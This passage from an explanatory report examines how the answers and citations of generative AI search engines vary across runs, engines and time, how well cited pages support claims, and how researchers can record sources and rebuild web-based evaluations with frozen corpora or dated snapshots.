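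| All | 0.69 | 0.60 | 68% | 74% |

Overall, two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. In about 41% of those disagreements, both lists contained both of the competing items. Answers to some questions varied far more, and one question about board games produced 105 different games over 50 runs.

Changes to the web are very unlikely to have caused this. Half of the ChatGPT cells took less than seven minutes to collect, and cells for the other two engines typically took about three minutes. Answers from the beginning and end of a cell were also at least as similar as consecutive answers.

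Switching engines changed the answers more than repeating a question on the same engine did, with an average RBO of 0.51 between engines and 0.69 within an engine. The gap was more than twice as large for open-ended questions as for the most clear-cut ones. Engines could disagree even when each gave consistent answers. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity gave the same three sports, none of them Kambala, in all 100 of its answers. Switching country usually mattered much less, but it clearly affected at least one engine for about one question in six.

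Differences between questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in answer stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Objective questions got more stable answers than subjective ones. Questions the researchers had written themselves also got more stable answers, so tests that use invented questions may understate the variation real users see.

These results cover three engines in one week, and the mix of questions does not match everyday use. A language model extracted the lists, and its mistakes could look like variation. Those mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the 32%, since two people checked 180 of the lists and found no errors in the first item.

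### Why eight runs may not be enough

Companies that track how often chatbots recommend their products know that one answer per question isn't enough. An earlier study by Schulte and colleagues suggested seven or eight runs per question, but Martinez notes that it used a small set of Swiss queries. The study aimed to measure whether a brand appears, not whether it comes first.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether eight runs are enough to find the leader, the item that an engine puts first most often. About seven in ten cells had a clear leader, defined as one that came first at least 40 percentage points more often than its nearest rival. Eight runs almost always found a clear leader. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs found the leader only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%.

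Probability explains the difference. Suppose only two providers ever come first. If one comes first in 80% of answers, it will lead in a sample of eight answers 94% of the time. If it comes first in 52% of answers, it will lead 41% of the time, tie 27% of the time and trail 32% of the time. With 25 answers it would still lead only about 58% of the time, and reaching 95% would take around 1,700 answers. When the split is that close, it makes more sense to report that the two providers are about equally likely to come first than to keep looking for a winner.

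A user who asks once can't see how close other options came to being chosen, and the wording of the answer may hide this. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked several engines 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. For 27–40% of questions, depending on the engine, the three answers disagreed on whether to call any product the best.

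### Same sources, different answers?

If most of the variation came from the search, two answers based on the same search should be nearly alike. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues checked this using the queries and sources that the engines displayed. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same query and cited the same websites averaged an RBO of 0.82, while pairs with the same query but different websites averaged 0.77. Answers that shared sources were slightly more alike, but they still differed substantially.

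Perplexity's lists were slightly less stable than ChatGPT's, even though Perplexity reported only one search query across all the runs in 298 of its 400 cells. ChatGPT did so in just 2 of its cells.

However, the displayed sources are an incomplete record. Two answers that cite the same website may rely on different pages, and an engine may read pages that it never shows. It may also read the same pages in a different order. The random draw of tokens and the rounding differences described earlier add more variation. The researchers could not separate these causes from outside the engines.

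In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found almost the opposite for Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers from Reddit posts and comments. They ran 10,000 queries from 20 advice and support communities three times each, about five hours apart. The sources were usually either identical or very different between runs. For queries from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, and the typical overlap among the rest was 0.26.

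The text was almost identical in 89.6% of answer pairs that used the same posts, but in only 1 in 8,657 pairs whose posts differed. For queries from smaller communities, 24.6% of pairs used the same posts, and 74.8% of those had almost identical text. Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the variation comes from retrieval. They treat every answer as newly written, but if Reddit sometimes returned a stored answer, its posts and text would also match.

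The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Reddit Answers searches only Reddit and lists the posts behind each answer, so matching lists are good evidence of matching inputs, and much stronger evidence than matching website names on ChatGPT. Reddit may also have set its model to write with less randomness. Supplying the same posts again would probably reproduce most Reddit Answers responses closely, but the evidence for ChatGPT doesn't support the same conclusion.

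### When yes becomes no

A reversed answer might do more harm than a reshuffled list of board games. Kirsten and colleagues tested for reversals with 209 yes-or-no questions. They asked each one again after five minutes and after 24 hours, and another language model labelled every answer as yes, no or mixed. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview first answered no, which is correct, but answered yes five minutes later and again the next day.

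The table gives the share of answers whose label changed. The researchers set the temperature to 0 on the engines that allowed it.

| Engine | After 5 minutes | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search optional | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, always searches | 16% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| Google AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

Waiting a day made almost no difference, so new information did not cause most of these reversals. The steadiest engine was the one that could skip the search, and it usually did so on other questions from the same collection, which probably partly explains its stability. The same engine also reported Hatton as alive.

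These rates are higher than users would see on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that another model found hard to call, with an estimated 40–60% chance of a yes. Some reversals may also reflect inconsistent labelling of vague answers. The test is still reasonable evidence that answers to borderline questions can be unstable, and those are the questions where a confident answer is most misleading. The top ten Google results all took the same side on only 16% of the questions, so someone using ordinary search could usually see the disagreement on one page. A generative engine instead presents one side and may present the other the next time.

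Kirsten and colleagues also ran several thousand ordinary queries in July and August 2025 and again about two months later. The web pages that AI Overviews drew on overlapped by 18% between the two dates, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. The range of topics in the answers changed much less. For each query, the researchers listed the main concepts that came up across all engines and measured the share each engine mentioned. That share stayed nearly constant even where most of the sources had changed.

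This is reassuring for someone who wants a general overview. But the test is loose, because an engine could drop one concept, add another and keep the same score. The test also cannot detect a reversal, since "Soria borders Navarre" and "Soria does not border Navarre" cover the same topic.

### Separating noise from drift

The overlap of only 18% after two months may not be entirely due to change over time. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions through OpenAI's API twice on one day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%, and the queries the model wrote overlapped by 2.7%. The engines and questions differ from those in the 2025 study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show that comparing one answer from July with one from September can't separate drift, which is lasting change, from the noise that would appear anyway.

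Tests at short intervals help measure the noise. Sielinski, of the company IQRush, sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to three engines every day for nine days. The websites cited for the same query typically overlapped by about 0.30 on Gemini, 0.33–0.40 on OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 on Perplexity. Sielinski also repeated the queries on running gear every ten minutes for about four hours. The engines ranked in the same order of stability, and checks of the cited pages showed that most had not changed. According to Martinez, Schulte and colleagues obtained similar results over 45 days, with sources overlapping by about 0.34–0.42 from day to day and by about the same amount between runs within 24 hours.

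Over a few days, then, drift is small compared with noise, but longer periods are different. Chen and Koudas collected daily answers to their 651 questions from 24 June to 21 September 2026, for a total of 143,249 answers and 396,188 citations. They counted how often the engines cited each page and compared pages on the same website, so that a site's general popularity would not affect the result.

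The totals for odd and even days had a correlation of 0.82, which implies that day-to-day chance accounted for only about 10% of the differences between pages. This comparison misses slower changes because the odd and even days both run from June to September, so a page that was popular in July but not in September would still get similar totals on each. The researchers therefore divided the 90 days into six two-week periods. Within a single period, 63–67% of the differences between pages were repeatable. The table shows how much of the pattern two separate periods had in common.

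| Engine | Two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The figures for Perplexity are weak evidence because 96% of its answers had no citations. The decline for the other two engines is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on a single survey of sources. Repeating a question 50 times in one afternoon averages out the noise and accurately shows which pages the engine cites that afternoon, but not which pages it will cite in ten weeks.

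Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to the engines writing new queries for every answer and to their search results changing over weeks. Only the change in results can explain a lasting trend, since random rewording of queries adds similar noise every day. The researchers reran the questions up to early October and recorded which pages the search returned. Those records explained 42% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations during the last days of the study, but only 14% during the first two weeks. That fits a gradual change in the results, but it doesn't show whether publishers edited their pages, OpenAI altered its search system, or both.

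### Does the API show what users see?

Chen and Koudas collected their answers through APIs, as did Sielinski, because programs can use an API far more easily than a website. But APIs and websites give different results, so these findings may not hold for people who use the websites.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to the ChatGPT website and then to OpenAI's API, typically 0.17 seconds after the website answered. The websites cited in the two answers overlapped by an average of 12.0%, compared with 14.8% for Gemini. The web could not have changed in that time, but asking the same chatbot website twice would also produce different answers because of ordinary noise. The overlap between ChatGPT and Gemini was lower, at 5.4%, and 76.7% of those comparisons had no cited website in common. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) also describes a test of 11,500 queries by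 Grossman and colleagues, who found an average overlap below 0.2 among the sources of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini.

To reduce the effect of noise, Jiang and colleagues ran each of 80 questions 20 times on the ChatGPT website and 20 times through the API, then pooled the citations. They calculated precision, the share of the API's cited pages that the website also cited, and recall, the share of the website's cited pages that the API also cited.

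| Model | What had to match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Exact page | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.3 | Website | 27.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Exact page | 23.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Website | 40.5% | 23.9% |

After 20 attempts, the API had cited only about one in eight of the pages that ChatGPT cited on its website. The researchers then added every page the API had retrieved but not cited, along with five pages of Google results. For GPT-5.5, the combined set included 26.2% of the pages and 48.7% of the websites that ChatGPT had cited. The match may be somewhat better for the links that users notice, because the researchers also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT had attached to a citation but not necessarily displayed.

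Part of the gap may come from the models. The ChatGPT website doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered GPT-5.6 Luna, but they could not confirm this. Jiang and colleagues found that two of their sessions switched to a fallback model without notice, after 14 and 16 successful runs. A researcher who missed the switch would have mistaken a change of model for ordinary variation.

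In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias through both the ChatGPT website and the API. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points between the two, so testing through the API may be good enough for some purposes. Turning on web search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to eight points and generally making repeated answers less consistent. In the least consistent condition, answers to the same question differed across three runs 21% of the time.

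The website and the API often cited different sources even when they gave the same answer. A researcher who wants an average score can probably use the API and allow for a small error, but a regulator who wants to know which sources ChatGPT showed shoppers in July needs records collected from the website that month.

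## Can an answer built from live sources be checked later?

A regulator who has saved an answer from the ChatGPT website still has to check, for each cited sentence, whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the sentence and whether the sentence is true. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a case that shows why support and truth need separate checks. Researchers asked a chatbot what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. A BBC Hindi article published that day gave 7%, but the chatbot found an industry website that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The website supported the answer, but the researchers marked the answer wrong because it did not match the BBC article. Deciding which figure is correct would take evidence beyond these two pages.

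### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an answer's claims. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both measures to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark.

Suppose the investor's June answer about dividends makes four claims and has five citations:

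| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays 50 cents a share each quarter | Annual report | Yes |
| (same claim) | News article | Yes |
| It dropped its promise of annual increases in May | Company announcement | Yes |
| The new policy will last two years | Analyst's blog | No, the blog gives no period |
| (same claim) | Business magazine | No, the page does not exist |
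| The next payment is in September | None | – |

Precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

Recall = 2 supported claims / 4 claims = 50%

An engine can raise either score without improving the answer. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave the unsupported claim about two years in place. Attaching a dozen pages to every claim might raise recall, but readers would have to search through many irrelevant ones. Neither score measures whether the claims are true. The first claim has two supporting pages but is false if the company raised its payment to 55 cents last week. The claim about September has no citation but may be correct.

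### Two tests from 2025

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

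The AI search tools often gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken web addresses, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. Few people use a chatbot to find the source of an excerpt, so these failure rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

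The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy, at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

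When Radio France tested Gemini with a question about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact. It also linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

The assistants were asked to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than usual. The reviewers also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. The assistants were improving, since the share of the BBC's answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since a similar BBC test some months earlier.

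### Audits of 2026 systems

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 reached very different figures. Xu and colleagues split Overviews on trending searches from March and April into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of them. For 4.1% of the claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other. One Overview, for example, stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source described a flyby. The pages did not address the other 7.0%. The researchers did not read social media pages, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram supplied about 13% of the citations, so some of those unaddressed claims may have had support that the researchers missed.

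For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September. Software compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and found support for 47.1%. People who checked a sample were more lenient than the software, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting these as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the corrected figure to about 40%.

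The gap doesn't show that Google's Overviews got worse between April and September. Half of the trending searches were about sport, while many of the health questions were long and complicated. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, a more generous test. The two teams used different software to judge whether the pages supported the claims.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. Answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. The researchers suggest that Google's model may write mainly from what it learned in training and find citations afterwards. If so, checking the cited page would not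 reveal where a mistake came from.

Checking the truth of each claim takes more work, and the evidence may not exist. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* describes an August 2026 audit of 1,257 claims about local businesses. For 20 of the 182 businesses, the auditors found evidence that contradicted at least one claim, but they could not confirm or refute 479 claims (38%).

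Support is often weaker in the long reports of deep research agents, which search the web many times before writing. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the 11 commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the cited facts. More searching made this worse. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's score from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The scoring was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it and uncertain cases counted as failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the decline matters more than the exact scores.

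In everyday chats, a reader often can't see the page that supports a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with test prompts sent through the companies' APIs. The citation next to a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims matched pages that the model had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the model had retrieved.

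### Broken and invented links

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classifies a failed link as real but dead if the archive has a copy of the page, and as invented if it has none.

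Across ten models and agents, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% appeared to be invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed, but about two-thirds of those had once worked. For four of OpenAI's search models, every failed link appeared to be invented. Some of the "invented" addresses may have been real, because the archive doesn't contain every page. The researchers also tested the links after the answers had been collected, so some pages may have disappeared in the meantime.

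Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings, checked 16 million web addresses cited by AI assistants. beSpacific's *New Study* quotes Ahrefs' finding that 2.38% of the pages ChatGPT cited returned a "not found" error, compared with a baseline of 0.84%. The table lists these figures with those from the other tests.

| Source | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Land, on the Tow Center's test | Gemini and Grok 3 | More than half of responses had invented or broken links |
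| beSpacific, quoting Ahrefs | ChatGPT | 2.38% of cited pages not found |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents | 5–18% of links failed; 3–13% probably invented |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models | 0–6% of links failed |
| Amani and colleagues | Four chatbots and their APIs | 1–2% of links invented |

Software can prevent most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is harder to fix citations to pages that only weakly support a sentence, because a program has to compare the meaning of the sentence with that of the page.

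### When the page changes after the answer

Even a well-sourced answer becomes harder to check as its sources change. AI Overviews cite a median of eight pages. If each page had a 98% chance of staying unchanged each month, 78% of pages would be unchanged after a year, but all eight would be unchanged only 14% of the time (0.98⁹⁶).

It is at least easy to notice when a page has been deleted or has moved without a redirect. A publisher may instead put the page behind a paywall, so that the link works but the reader sees only the opening lines. Sites may also show different versions to different countries. A German auditor may see a price in euros on a shop's page where an American server received one in dollars.

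Many sites also block automated visitors, so a person may be able to read a page that an auditor's software can't. Rao and colleagues found that 6.6–17.0% of links, depending on the model, returned the error code that usually indicates blocking, and most of these links were to academic publishers' sites. Agnoli and colleagues could not judge 10.9% of the statements in the Overviews they studied because at least one cited page was unreadable.

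Edits are the hardest changes to detect because the page still opens and looks normal. Suppose an answer cites a live news page for an earthquake's death toll of 1,600, and a week later the page gives 3,000. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had misread its source. An auditor could also miss a real misreading if the publisher later corrects the page and the new text happens to match the model's answer.

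### False pages and outdated knowledge

Live retrieval brings in newly published falsehoods as well as new facts. A search engine looks for pages that match its query, and when a rumour is an hour old, the only matching pages may be ones that repeat it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) documents one case of chatbots using an unreliable source.

AI-written pages add to the problem. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for search rank. An AI-written page may be accurate, but if it repeats a chatbot's mistake and another chatbot cites it, the mistake appears to have an independent source.

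Chatbots can often reject well-known falsehoods. In 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In one question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, every chatbot caught the error. The chatbots did better than the search engines overall, but Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

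Small errors in a question are harder for a chatbot to catch. In the Stanford test, four leading models correctly answered 88–96% of multiple-choice questions about the day's American and Canadian news, but accuracy fell to 19–70% when the researchers added a subtle false detail to the questions. A chatbot can probably find many fact-checks of a famous propaganda story, but none of a detail that a user has just misremembered.

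A model that relies only on its training can't pick up false information from a newly published page, but it also misses recent news, as in the earlier case of the boxer Ricky Hatton. Amani and colleagues took prompts for which each model had chosen to search and repeated them with search turned off. Another model rated the factuality of each answer on a scale up to 5. Search raised the score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but lowered it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.41 to 3.29.

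Search can also return old information. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also some that presented outdated information as current or missed a change of policy. Old training data or an old web page could cause such errors.

### The smallest useful record

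To make one answer checkable, its keeper needs five things for each source. For the first claim in the dividend answer, they might look like this:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | "The quarterly dividend is 50 cents a share." | Lets a reader check support in seconds |
| Address | The web address of the annual report | Identifies the publisher and leads to the current version |
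| Time of retrieval | 14 June 2026, 09:32 UTC | Shows how current the evidence was |
| Hash | A code of 64 characters | Reveals any later change |
| Stored copy | The text that the model received | Survives edits and deletion, and shows the passage in context |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different code. It is best to hash only the extracted text, because adverts and timestamps can change the rest of a page on every visit. A hash shows that a text has changed but not how, so it can't replace the saved copy. A dishonest record-keeper could also alter the copy and calculate a new hash, which would be hard to detect unless an outsider had received the original hash at the time.

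The record should also show which passage supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim needs a link to specific evidence, including evidence that contradicts it, and that a log of an agent's actions is not enough. A log might show that the assistant opened both the annual report and the May announcement, but not that they conflict on future increases or which one the assistant relied on. The record also has to include pages that the model read but did not cite, since many claims depend on them.

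### Copyright, privacy and storage

Storing the pages behind each answer is cheap for most companies. If the text of a page takes 20 kilobytes, the 26 pages per question in Chen and Koudas's test of OpenAI's model come to about half a megabyte. A company that answers 1,000 questions a day would add roughly half a gigabyte daily, while a search engine that answers a billion would add 520 terabytes. Saving each version of a page only once, labeled by its hash, would reduce these amounts considerably.

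Copyright is a bigger obstacle because the stored text usually belongs to someone else. The rules on private copies, research and quotation differ between countries, and sharing a full copy with an outside auditor is riskier than keeping it. Stanford HAI notes that the BBC has threatened legal action against AI companies that collect its content without permission. A cautious company could keep only a short passage and a hash, and rely on a public archive for the full page, though the archive may have no copy from the day the system read the page.

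Privacy rules can require a company or researcher to delete evidence that an auditor would want to keep. A question about symptoms or debts may reveal a lot about the person who asked it, and the retrieved pages may name other people. Amani and colleagues obtained users' conversations with explicit consent under European data protection law. They won't publish the conversations and will delete them within three years, so outsiders can't recheck the results against them. Agnoli and colleagues, who used questions from a public benchmark, could publish their full dataset.

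Some products already provide parts of the record. Google's AI Overviews can include text fragments in their links, which take the reader to the relevant words on the page. If the publisher later edits those words, the link may no longer lead to them. The link also doesn't include the retrieval time or a copy of the page. Anthropic's Citations API gives developers the exact characters in a source document that a citation refers to. A developer who also saves each document with its address, retrieval time and hash has the whole record. Someone using a public chatbot has to save the answer and its sources by hand, preferably on the same day.

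## How can an evaluation or study be repeated when the model and the web change?

A saved record lets someone check an old answer, but to repeat a whole evaluation, a researcher needs new answers under the old conditions. The web pages may have changed since, and the provider may have retired the model. Evaluators can preserve web pages fairly well, but they can keep a model only if they have its weights.

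### Why nobody can rerun a score from the live web

WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks for web agents, which are models that operate a browser. One task asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Nobody can complete it as written now, because hotels don't sell rooms for past dates. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) checked every task and found more than 75 with fixed dates. Researchers who reuse these tasks usually move the dates forward, but the new date affects the difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. One team moved the dates forward by eight months, while many others did not explain what they had done.

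Some results also depend on where and when the agent runs. A search for locksmiths who are "open now" has a different answer at midnight than at midday, and the sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some countries. Many sites try to block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that tell people from programs. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results. Eight came with no location, and eight came with no explanation of how the team had treated blocked visits. Teams also changed the test. One dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, and another relaxed a search for a five-star recipe to 4.5 stars.

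The researchers test agents on the live web but standardise everything else. A script sets each date relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead. Each of the 535 revised tasks names the website the agent must use. A person may solve a CAPTCHA, and the team may retry a task after an outage but not after a mistake by the agent. The researchers recommend using a US IP address for every run. Two people judge each result against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

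Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original set. The revised set has harder tasks, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of the old ones, so the gap doesn't show that Operator got worse or that OpenAI exaggerated. The rules make the procedure repeatable, but the results can still change when hotels sell out or sites change their layouts.

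*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) replaces the live web with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop that run on a researcher's own machine, each in six designs that imitate different eras of the web. The agents' 231 goals, the articles and the products stay the same, so only the design can explain a consistent difference in scores. The live web could not have isolated the effect of design, because a real site usually changes its content at the same time. Agents that worked from screenshots were more vulnerable to a new design than those that read the page's text, but the text-based agents coped poorly with other designs after training on only one. Training on examples from several designs raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%. However, coping with old designs may not prepare an agent for new ones.

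### How to freeze a piece of the web

Researchers can also save the pages and have every system search the same collection, called a frozen corpus. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult research questions that agents had previously answered by searching the live web. They worked in four steps:

1. **Collecting documents.** They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, at least one page would not download.
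2. **Verifying the evidence.** Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue and checking that a person could answer the whole question from them. Of the remaining 1,005 questions, 830 passed.
3. **Adding misleading documents.** GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers downloaded up to 100 Google results for each. These pages cover related subjects, so an agent has to pick out the evidence from plausible distractions.
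4. **Indexing.** The researchers removed duplicates, which left 100,195 documents, and built local search tools for them. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents.

With the pages fixed, the researchers could change the search tool alone. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search that compares meanings. Claude Opus 4 improved from 15.5% to 36.1%. A comparison on the live web would have mixed the effects of the search engine and the model.

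A score also depends on how the model searches the pages, so freezing them isn't enough to make the score repeatable. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the same benchmark from 69.0% to 80.0% by letting it search the files directly with ordinary text commands instead of a search engine. Repeating a score therefore requires the original search tool and its settings as well as the documents.

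The filtering also removed about a third of the original questions, many because a page was missing or hard to download, so the remaining questions favour stable, accessible sites. The researchers also collected the documents with these questions in mind. *CORE* (2026) still uses all 830 questions and the original documents, but also reports a version that moves the questions to an independent collection of 553 million documents and keeps a question only if the collection supports every step of the reasoning. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller general collection, about 11 million pages from Microsoft's Bing search engine, as a stand-in for the web.

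### A search engine that stops on 1 October

An evaluator can use a search service that returns only what existed by a certain date, instead of choosing pages for each question. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks and a snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026. The service returns the stored text of a page from that date or earlier and never falls back on the live version. It applies the cutoff to every request, and the agent never sees the date.

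Keeping later information out is the main difficulty, because a page with an old publication date may contain recent edits. When the researchers tested the service, they looked for 1,100 items created after various cutoffs and found none. They also ran 600 search sessions on research papers and software libraries, and four sessions returned material that was too recent or impossible to date.

A forecasting test looked for subtler leaks. A model used the snapshot to predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The market price at the cutoff served as a benchmark because it reflects what traders knew then. A model that clearly beats it may have seen the outcome. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result:

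Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. With the snapshot, the model did about as well as the market. With a filter that checked only publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052, which suggests that the filter let later information through. With only 150 questions, a small leak could still go unnoticed.

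Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the service does not reconstruct the search ranking of 1 October. In their tests it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. An agent could therefore find these more easily than a person searching on that day, even if every page dated from before the cutoff. A rerun next year could also return the same pages in a different order. A newer model may have learned about later events in training, which no restriction on search can prevent.

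These flaws probably matter little for OWE-Bench itself. Offering search had no measurable effect on average scores, partly because agents seldom used it. The flaws would matter much more in a test of news questions.

### What a frozen corpus can't measure

A frozen corpus makes comparisons fair, but it stops testing how a system copes with change. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, measured how far the two kinds of test can diverge by running the same models on live and saved pages:

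| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, and some sites sent automated visitors empty or garbled text. Adverts and menus took up much of the text that a model could read at once. The researchers warn that the gaps are not due only to changes in the web, because the saved collection, which they built from the benchmarks' official sources and checked by hand, was also easier to search. Still, a buyer who saw only the 68.3% for GPT-4o-mini would have greatly overestimated its performance on the open web.

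*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 tasks, such as researching and designing a slide presentation. The researchers used the live web despite its instability because choosing pages in advance would remove much of the difficulty of finding information. To limit the effect of changes to the web, they ask for facts that appear on several sites and do not depend on the date, and they have a policy for repairing or retiring outdated tasks. Requiring facts that do not depend on the date is sensible for a presentation on the history of video games, but it excludes questions about matters such as a company's current dividend policy, where coping with change matters most.

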